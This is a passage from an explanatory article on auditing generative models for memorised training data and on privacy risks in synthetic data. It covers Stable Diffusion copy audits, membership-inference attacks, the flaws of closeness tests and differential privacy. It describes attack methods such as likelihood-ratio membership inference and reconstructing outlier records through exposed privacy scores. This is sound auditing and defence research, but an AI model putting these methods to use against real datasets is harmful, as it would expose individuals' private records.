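Controls that were in the training data cause misses instead of false alarms. Cooper and colleagues gave a language model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a Wikipedia passage and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training data ended, but 12 of these contained older text. Several of the 12 scored very high, which raised the cutoff. At the strictest level, removing the 12 raised the estimated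 share of memorised training passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. This is another reason for the hospital to keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split.

### Two wrong ways to audit Stable Diffusion

Majhi and Bagchi used ranked p-values to audit Stable Diffusion v1.4. The null hypothesis of each test is that the model does not reproduce a particular training image.

The candidates came from *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024), which collected 3,000 prompts that make the first version of Stable Diffusion reproduce 151 training images. Hong, Oh and Sung searched for prompts with an unusually strong effect on the model's noise prediction, ran a reverse image search on the results, and checked the matches by eye. Majhi and Bagchi could still download 61 of the 151 training images. For each one, they generated images from its prompts, typically about 21 images, and used their median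 SSCD similarity to the training image as its score.

One way to get a p-value is to rank the source image among random images by similarity to the generated ones. When Majhi and Bagchi tried this on 2,365 control images that the model had not memorised, it produced 596 false discoveries. This happened because, as noted earlier, generated images resemble the photograph that their caption describes, so the source image can rank highly just because the model followed the caption.

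A second approach compares the score with the similarity that ordinary captions produce between generated images and their own source photographs. This is the right comparison, but it is easy to get the spread wrong. Suppose a memorised image has 21 generated images. To see how high their median similarity could be without copying, an auditor might repeatedly draw 21 values at random from a large pool with one generated image per control caption.

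The pool mixes captions, and some captions lead to higher similarities than others. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between captions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance among images from the same caption. If the score were the average of $n$ similarities instead of the median, its variance would be

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n} \quad\text{for one caption,}\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{n} \quad\text{for draws from the pool}$$

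Mixing captions averages out the differences between them, even when the statistic is a median, but generating more images from one caption does not. Majhi and Bagchi measured a standard deviation of 0.016 for draws from the pool and 0.050 for real captions, so the null distribution was about a third as wide as it should have been. Using that distribution, they would have declared 47 of the 61 images memorised at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

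### The corrected audit

For the correct version, Majhi and Bagchi generated 12 images from each of 300 control captions and took the median similarity for each caption, as they did for the candidates. They call an image certified if the procedure flags it at a false-discovery rate of 5%. That rate is guaranteed for the certified images as a group, not for any one of them.

| Method | Images flagged, out of 61 |
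|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff: any generated image with similarity above 0.5 | 39 |
| Median similarity, draws from the mixed pool (faulty) | 47 |
| Median similarity, 61 control captions | 32 |
| Median similarity, 300 control captions | 36 |
| Median similarity, 300 control captions, adaptive version | 44 |
| Highest similarity, 300 control captions | about 46 |

With only 61 control captions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/62, and the procedure must flag either no images or at least 20. It flagged 32, all of them more similar to their generated images than any control was. With 300 control captions, it flagged four more images, which had less extreme scores.

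Adding captions helps more than generating more images per caption. With 300 captions, generating one image per candidate and caption yielded about 31 certified images on average, and generating two yielded 37. Generating more than two brought no further gain. Majhi and Bagchi caution that these numbers come from one model and one benchmark.

The fixed cutoff and the audit based on medians both flag thirty images, while nine are flagged only by the cutoff and six only by the audit. For the nine, typically just 7% of the generated images exceeded the cutoff, too few to move a median. The highest similarity is a better score for such occasional copying. Because a maximum tends to rise with the number of images, Majhi and Bagchi used the same number of images, 12, for each candidate and each control caption. They then certified about 46 images, including all six that only the audit had flagged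 and about seven of the nine that only the cutoff had flagged.

Only one of the 2,365 control images exceeded the fixed cutoff, so the choice was defensible. But nobody could have known this without controls, and the same cutoff might perform very differently on another model or dataset.

Hong and colleagues had already confirmed that all 61 candidates were memorised, so the audit could hardly make a false discovery among them, and the evidence on false alarms comes from the controls. Majhi and Bagchi randomly split the control captions 20,000 times, treating 61 as candidates and the other 239 as controls. The audit flagged any of the 61 in only 0.01% of splits, partly because, with 239 controls, it has to flag at least six candidates or none.

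An image that the test fails to certify may still be a copy. The 25 uncertified images had a median similarity of 0.076, only slightly above the controls, but as a group their similarities were higher than chance would explain. Cooper and colleagues similarly note that a text passage below the cutoff may still be stored in the model in a way that a particular prompt doesn't reveal.

Related models reproduce many of the same images. Stable Diffusion v1.5, which continues the training of v1.4, had 35 certified images, of which 32 were also certified for v1.4. A popular third-party model, built by training v1.5 further, had 30, of which 29 were also certified for v1.4. These models may have inherited their copies with the network's weights, so the overlap doesn't show that separate training runs would memorise the same images.

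### Judging attempts to stop copying

Hong and colleagues compared four methods meant to prevent copying when a model generates an image. One inserts random words into the prompt, and another inserts random numbers. A third adjusts the prompt's embedding before generation starts, to weaken the prompt's effect on the noise prediction. The fourth changes how strongly the network attends to the marker that opens the prompt, which draws attention away from the words that trigger the copy.

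Majhi and Bagchi regenerated all the images under each mitigation, including those for the control captions, since a mitigation can change ordinary images too. They tried the embedding adjustment at two strengths.

| Mitigation | Certified images | Images over the fixed cutoff | Generated images over the cutoff, out of 1,811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 |
| Four random words | 11 | 22 | 171 |
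| Four random numbers | 10 | 22 | 181 |
| Embedding adjustment | 0 | 21 | 73 |
| Embedding adjustment, stronger | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Attention change | 6 | 17 | 114 |

Most of the mitigations roughly halve the number of memorised images according to the fixed cutoff, but remove between two-thirds and all of them according to the audit. The embedding adjustment appears to remove every memorised image in the second column, but 21 training images still had at least one close match.

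The two columns differ because the audit uses the median. If a mitigation reduces the share of copies among an image's generations from 80% to 10%, the median falls to the level of the controls, but one generation in ten is still a copy. A user who generates 20 images would probably receive at least one copy. Majhi and Bagchi recommend using the highest similarity, ranked against controls, to count the remaining copies.

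An image can also lose its certification when other images' p-values rise, because the Benjamini-Hochberg limit is stricter when fewer p-values are small. With 61 candidates and 300 controls, the procedure flags either no images or at least five. If a mitigation stopped the model from copying 57 of the images but the model still copied the other four every time, none of the four would be certified.

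Majhi and Bagchi therefore compared each image's similarity before and after mitigation to show that copying had decreased. The median similarity fell for all 36 certified images under every mitigation, typically by 0.26 to 0.43, while the control captions' median similarity changed by less than 0.01. This is strong evidence that the mitigations reduce copying, but not that they end it.

At the strongest setting Hong and colleagues tried, the embedding adjustment cut the share of generated images above the cutoff from 45% to 0.1%, but a standard score for how well an image matches its prompt also fell from 0.273 to 0.242. They warn that after a drop of about this size, the images may be only marginally related to the prompts. The method did no measurable harm on ordinary prompts.

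### When many images share a template

An audit that tests the wrong unit can miss copying entirely. For this reason, the test of Stable Diffusion 2 mentioned earlier confirmed no source image, although most of the generated images copied some candidate. Majhi and Bagchi matched 197 prompts with the 164 candidates by caption and generated eight images per prompt. Only 40 of the 1,576 images had a similarity above 0.5 to the source matched to their own caption.

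The model had instead learned shared templates. Most of the sources were product photographs from a flooring company, including 65 versions of one room with different floors. A prompt for one floor reproduces the room, but not necessarily with that floor. Webster found 21 template copies and at most four exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2. The first version, whose makers had not removed duplicates from its training set, produced 45 template copies and 71 exact copies. Hong and colleagues count all memorised images with the same layout as one.

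Majhi and Bagchi then changed the score to the highest similarity between a generated image and any of the 164 candidates. They again took the median for each prompt and treated the control captions the same way. This flagged 189 of the 197 prompts. They also grouped the candidates into 56 families of similar images and flagged 27 of the families.

The error rates for these two results are less reliable than those for v1.4. The control captions describe many subjects, while most of the candidates show floors. A caption about flooring could produce an image similar to some candidate without any copying, so the controls may not be exchangeable with authentic images of floors. The families also have different scoring rules, which the proof by Bates and colleagues doesn't cover. Still, the typical score for the trigger prompts was 0.72, while the highest among the 300 control captions was 0.16.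 Subject matter alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

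## What a pass or a flag says about privacy and copyright

A copy test can show the hospital whether a synthetic record reproduces a training record. Privacy depends on what someone could learn about a patient from the whole release because her record was in the training set. A release can therefore pass the test and still compromise a patient's privacy, or be flagged without compromising it.

A synthetic record can pass the authenticity rule and still reveal private information. Suppose the hospital publishes only record Y from the earlier example, aged 65 with 14 months' survival, with a column added for treatment. The treatment listed is a trial drug that only patient 5 received in the whole country. If a different treatment counts as a distance of 1, record Y is 3.2 from its nearest patient, patient 3. It passes because that distance is greater than patient 3's local spacing of 2. But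 if the generator can output only drugs that occur in its training set, the drug shows that patient 5 was in that set and therefore that she has lung cancer.

Suppose the table is coarse and 300 of the 10,000 patients have the same row. A synthetic record with that row is at distance zero from a real patient, so the rule flags it. But if the hospital removed any one of the 300 and retrained, the row's share of the training set would fall only from 3% to 2.99%, and the generator would produce it about as often, so the flagged record harms none of them. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) makes the same objection to closeness measures: synthetic points very near real ones are no threat if they would appear there without any particular person's record.

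### Membership inference as a likelihood ratio

Both examples compare what the generator produces with a patient's record and without it. Membership inference tries to detect that difference. A copy test starts from a synthetic record and looks for a real one behind it, whereas a membership attack starts from a real record $x^*$, which the attacker already holds, and looks for its effect on the synthetic dataset $S$. The ideal score is

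$$\Lambda(x^*) = \frac{P(S \mid x^* \in T)}{P(S \mid x^* \notin T)}$$

where $T$ is the training set. If the attacker knew both probabilities, the Neyman-Pearson lemma would make this the most powerful attack at any false-positive rate (the share of outsiders it wrongly names as members). In practice the attacker has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train many "shadow" generators, half of them with the record and half without, but this is slow and requires knowing how the hospital's generator works. Other attacks need only the synthetic data and a reference set of real people from the same population.

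Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, propose an attack of the second kind, called DOMIAS. It divides the density of the synthetic data at the real record by the density of the population there:

$$\text{DOMIAS}(x^*) = \frac{p_G(x^*)}{p_R(x^*)}$$

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the same ratio, averaged over a ball, to define a copy. To see why the denominator matters, suppose that 5% of real patients and 5.5% of synthetic records fall in a small region around a common patient, while the shares around a rare patient are 0.1% and 0.3%. An attack that uses only synthetic density would pick the common patient as more likely to have been in the training data. DOMIAS scores the common patient at 1.1 and the rare patient at 3, so it picks the rare patient. The ratio also doesn't depend on units. Recording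 survival in years instead of months multiplies both densities by 12 and leaves the score unchanged, whereas the same change reversed the authenticity rule's result for record X.

On Californian housing data, DOMIAS beat five earlier attacks, and most of its advantage came from the denominator of its likelihood ratio. The attacks worked better when the generator trained for longer, and did little better than chance when the training set was large. Publishing more synthetic records also made DOMIAS more successful. On the records of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, it worked better against a minority who took a particular blood-pressure drug than against patients overall. Most of the older attacks made that minority look safer than everyone else.

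Van Breugel and colleagues also compared generators by quality and vulnerability, including a method that only adds noise to real records. This method achieved one of the best trade-offs between the two, even though every record it releases is a copy by the mixture model's definition. A count of copies and a measure of membership risk can therefore rank generators differently.

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, measure how much one record helps to explain the synthetic data. Their attack, Gen-LRA, estimates a density from the reference set $R$, estimates it again with $x^*$ added, and compares how probable the synthetic data are under each:

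$$I(x^*) = \log \hat p(S \mid R \cup \{x^*\}) - \log \hat p(S \mid R)$$

To keep the score local, they use only the ten synthetic records nearest to $x^*$. The density estimate places a small bell curve $K$ on each of the $n$ reference records and averages them. If the width of the curves stays fixed, a synthetic record $s$ contributes

$$\log\left[\frac{n}{n+1}\left(1 + \frac{K(s - x^*)}{n\,\hat p_R(s)}\right)\right]$$

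This is positive exactly when $K(s-x^*)$ exceeds $\hat p_R(s)$. So a synthetic record close to $x^*$ is evidence of membership, and the evidence is stronger where few real people have similar records.

Ward and colleagues tested seven attacks on nine generators and 15 datasets. The table gives the average AUC for some of the attacks. AUC here is the probability that an attack scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5.

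| Generator | Gen-LRA | DOMIAS | Distance to nearest synthetic record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.665 |
| TabDDPM | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.585 |
| TabSyn | 0.583 | 0.561 | 0.585 |
| TVAE | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.529 |
| CTGAN | 0.533 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.520 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

On average, Gen-LRA did best on every generator except TabSyn, where the plain distance did very slightly better. A few people are much easier to identify than these averages suggest, even though most of the averages look harmless. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Gen-LRA found 3.1% of the training records, so being flagged by the attack multiplies a person's odds of membership by 31. If half of the attacker's candidates were in the training set, 97% of the people flagged would be members, compared with 24% if only 1% of the candidates were.

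At that strict level, an attacker using the plain distance identified 1.6% of the training records, and one using DOMIAS identified 0.2%. So closeness carries information about membership when an attacker measures it from each real person's record and compares it with the distances for people outside the training data.

Synthetic text can leak in the same way. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, planted test sentences, called canaries, in collections of film reviews, news articles and sentence pairs, then fine-tuned a language model on each collection. Their attacker sees only the text the model then generates. One version of the attack fits a simple model of word sequences to that text, computes a canary's probability under this simple model, and divides it by the canary's average probability under models fitted to other generators' output. The attacks reached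 an AUC of 0.74 on the reviews, 0.68 on the news and 0.77 on the sentence pairs. Each canary appeared several times in the training data, so an ordinary sentence that appears once is probably safer.

Text that a model has memorised doesn't always appear in its output. An attacker who could query the model detected improbable canaries most easily, but these canaries left fewer traces in the synthetic text. Overall, a canary had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the text as from the model. A hospital that finds no copies in its synthetic notes therefore can't conclude that the model is safe to publish.

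### Pass/fail tests of closeness

Many vendors and researchers certify synthetic tables with three simpler tests. The tests use the number of synthetic records identical to a training record, the distance to the closest training record, and the nearest neighbour distance ratio. A table passes if it has no more identical matches than a held-out set, and if the 5th percentile of each of the other two measures is at least as large as the held-out set's.

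*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) gives two counterexamples. If the hospital published the real records of its held-out patients as "synthetic" data, the two sets of distances would be identical and all three tests would pass. A second release contains a barely altered copy of every outlier in the training set, plus five times as many copies of one typical point as there are training records. It also passes, because the repeated point determines the 5th percentile.

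The tests can themselves leak training data if a vendor lets users run them. An attacker submits a synthetic dataset twice, with and without a target's record, and checks whether the share of identical matches changes. If it does, the target was in the training set. This attack was always right and took less than a second. A longer attack reconstructs whole records by changing one column at a time and tracking the reported distances. It recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, depending on the dataset and generator. For CTGAN trained on US census records, none of the outliers appeared among the sampled records, but the attack recovered 80% of them by using the scores to correct near misses, so most of that leak came from the privacy test rather than the generator. A hospital that publishes one table and keeps the scores private would not be open to these attacks.

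In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) show that a pass means little even without such access. They tried three older generators on three datasets and attacked 100 unusual records for each of the nine generator-dataset pairs, training 1,000 shadow generators per record. In seven pairs, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests. In the pair with the most failures, 12% of the synthetic datasets failed, and the attack worked just as well on those that passed.

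In one experiment, an attacker targeted each of the 1,000 census records used to train a Bayesian network. The AUC, calculated separately for each person, measures how well the attacker can tell releases based on that person's record from releases without it. It was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54 of them, although every dataset passed. The average distance to the training data showed no relation to the risk.

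The most vulnerable record was a real case of the trial-drug problem. Only one person in the census data had "Holland-Netherlands" as country of birth. The country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets CTGAN produced when trained on that record, and in none when trained without it. The attack reached an AUC of 0.94, while just checking for the country would give 0.96. The synthetic records with that country were not the closest ones to this person's record, so no cutoff on distance would have singled them out.

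Yao and colleagues found the same pattern with two diffusion models. All 20 datasets passed the distance test, yet in most of them an attacker with access to the model's internals could identify more than 20% of the training records with no false positives. But each trial included only 200 records from outside the training data, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Closeness tests have a reasonable defence. They take little compute, and Yao and colleagues accept that they detect the worst failures, such as a release made up mostly of copies. Attacks that use shadow generators are so slow that few hospitals would run them before every release. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, timed one at 5 to 21 hours for ten target records. A closeness test can also be useful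 without proving anonymity, because a failure is reason enough to stop a release.

This supports using the tests as a first check, but not the claim, which Ganev and De Cristofaro trace to one vendor, that data passing all three tests are "truly anonymous". Of the twelve synthetic-data companies they examined, almost all advertised compliance with privacy law, while five offered no differential privacy and relied on closeness measures or filters.

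### Deleting the flagged records

Alaa and colleagues proposed using the authenticity rule as a filter. Deleting a copied record prevents anyone from reading the patient's details from it. The filter would not help patient 5, because the record that exposes her passes the rule. Deleting records can also leave a trace.

The rule flags every synthetic record within half a patient's local spacing of her own record, so filtering leaves an empty ball around each patient with a radius of at least half her local spacing. The more records the hospital generates, the easier this hole is to notice. In the earlier two-dimensional example, half the spacing of a patient with the average spacing of 0.89 is 0.445. Without the filter, a ball of that radius around her would hold only 0.2 records on average if the hospital generated as many records as it has patients, and would be empty 82% of the time. If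 the hospital generated 100 times as many, the ball would hold about 20, so an empty one would almost certainly indicate a real patient.

Ganev and De Cristofaro produced such holes with points in a plane. They drew 100,000 datasets from the true distribution, deleted every point too close to a training point, and could then locate all the training outliers. No generator was trained on the training data, so the filter alone revealed the outliers. They add that this doesn't work in higher dimensions unless the attacker targets specific records. In ten dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 1,024, so the hospital would have to generate roughly 20,000 times as many records as it has patients for the holes to be equally clear.

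A narrower cutoff leaves smaller holes. With the best cutoff in the two-dimensional example, 0.163, the ball would hold an average of 2.7 records even if the release were 100 times the size of the training set, and would be empty by chance 7% of the time. Deleting the clearest copies probably does more good than harm for one release about as large as the training set, but it may expose the unusual patients it should protect if a service generates unlimited records from a table with few columns. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest removing records by their overfitting score instead, but leave this to future work. Any filter that uses the training data could leave a similar pattern.

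### Audits with a control group

A hospital that can't train thousands of generators can still go beyond a closeness test by using its held-out patients as a control group. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) randomly assign each person to the training set or the held-out set. They then list details that belong to only one person, such as a phone number or an unusual phrase, and count how many appear in the synthetic text. Matches with held-out people must be coincidences, which the researchers call phantoms.

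If the generator has learned nothing from its training data, each matched detail is as likely to belong to a training person as the original assignment makes it. Let $p$ be the probability of assigning a person to the training set, $\ell$ the number of matched details, and $d_i$ the number belonging to person $i$. The test reports a leak at level $\alpha$ if the number of matches with training people is at least

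$$\ell p + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_i d_i^2}$$

The sum of squares makes significance harder to reach when many matches come from the same few people. When a language model rewrote a set of newspaper comments, 1,358 of the 1,368 matched phrases came from the training set, but the result was not significant. The figures imply that a typical match belonged to someone with more than 400 matches, so the test had far fewer than 1,368 independent pieces of evidence.

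With a model fine-tuned on financial documents, Amin and colleagues found 763 matches of personal details, 492 with people in the training data and 271 with held-out people. They describe the 271, over 35% of the total, as phantoms. Since the two groups were equally large on average, about 271 of the training matches were probably coincidences too. The remaining 221 or so are 45% of the training matches, so the estimated leak is less than half of what a count of those matches alone would suggest.

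The same method can expose leaks that a search for copied phrases misses. Amin and colleagues had a language model rewrite six collections of documents, telling it to leave out personal details and avoid repeating sentences. In one set of postings, 116 of the 121 personal details that still matched came from the training half. On the newspaper comments, an attack based on similarity of meaning reached an AUC of 0.93, because the rewritten comments kept the substance of the originals.

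Pathak and colleagues offer a similar audit for tables. They measure the distance $d$ from each real record to its nearest synthetic record, fit one smooth curve to the distances for training records and another to those for held-out records, and compute

$$P(\text{member} \mid d) = \frac{f_{\text{member}}(d)}{f_{\text{member}}(d) + f_{\text{non-member}}(d)}$$

This turns the likelihood ratio into a probability by assuming that half of the candidates are members, so it overstates the risk if members are rarer. Computing the distances takes 30 to 90 minutes, and the audit then runs in seconds or minutes.

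The attack's accuracy ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) for most generators on UK census data to 97.5% for a Bayesian network on Texas hospital records. On the Texas data, it reached 84% against CTGAN, a generator that Ward and colleagues' best attack barely beat on average. Results this high need checking, because without a random split the two halves may differ for reasons unrelated to the generator. Pathak and colleagues also report many true positives on the census data at a false-positive rate of one in a million, but they could not have measured a rate that low with only about 85,000 outsiders in the test.

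Neither audit can certify that a release is safe. Pathak and colleagues note that a low measured risk may only mean that the attack is weak.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the difference that any one person can make to the output. A method $M$ for producing synthetic data is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $T$ and $T'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set $Y$ of possible releases,

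$$P(M(T) \in Y) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(T') \in Y)$$

The ideal membership ratio $\Lambda$ can then never exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$, and no attack can have a true-positive rate more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack that wrongly names 0.1% of outsiders can find at most 0.27% of members. Gen-LRA's average of 3.1% would be impossible unless $\varepsilon$ were at least 3.4. (A common weaker version of the definition allows a small extra probability $\delta$.)

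The limit applies to every attack, including future ones, and to any number of samples from a generator trained this way. No test of outputs can provide this guarantee, because a test examines one release and the guarantee covers everything the method might have released. Suppose a method publishes a patient's full record one time in 100 and harmless data otherwise. In 99 cases out of 100 a test would find nothing, but the method is still unsafe. An audit can only show that $\varepsilon$ is larger than some value. Applying the method of Amin and colleagues to the 116 matches out of 121 gives a lower bound of 1.6 on $\varepsilon$.

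The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows. Meeus and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon = 8$, which allows a ratio of almost 3,000, and the AUC of their strongest attack on the synthetic text fell to 0.5. Amin and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows a ratio of 22,000, and their match-counting test found no significant leak. These results suggest that the added noise protects people better in practice than the guarantee implies, though stronger attacks might do better. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but often makes the data much less useful, as van Breugel and colleagues point out.

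Differentially private data can still contain records that look like copies. On the financial documents, the private model's output matched 13,693 rare phrases, 7,269 from the training set and 6,424 from the held-out set. Amin and colleagues warn that even coincidental matches can cause problems in practice. If the hospital then deletes whatever the authenticity rule flags, the original guarantee no longer covers the release, because the filter uses the training data without adding noise. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that private generators became vulnerable again for the same reason when users could query unprotected closeness scores.

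### Copyright

A flag on a synthetic image or text may also raise the question of copyright, which depends on whether the output reproduces protected expression from an existing work. A ranking of distances can't show this. For example, the authenticity rule may flag a plain blue sky, in which there is little to protect, and pass a long new text that includes someone else's chorus. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the rights in nine German song lyrics, both by memorising them in its models and by reproducing them in its chatbot's answers to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, which resembles the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio. But it also had to decide whether the original elements of the lyrics were still recognisable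 and whether the legal exception for text and data mining applied, which are questions of law that copy tests don't cover.
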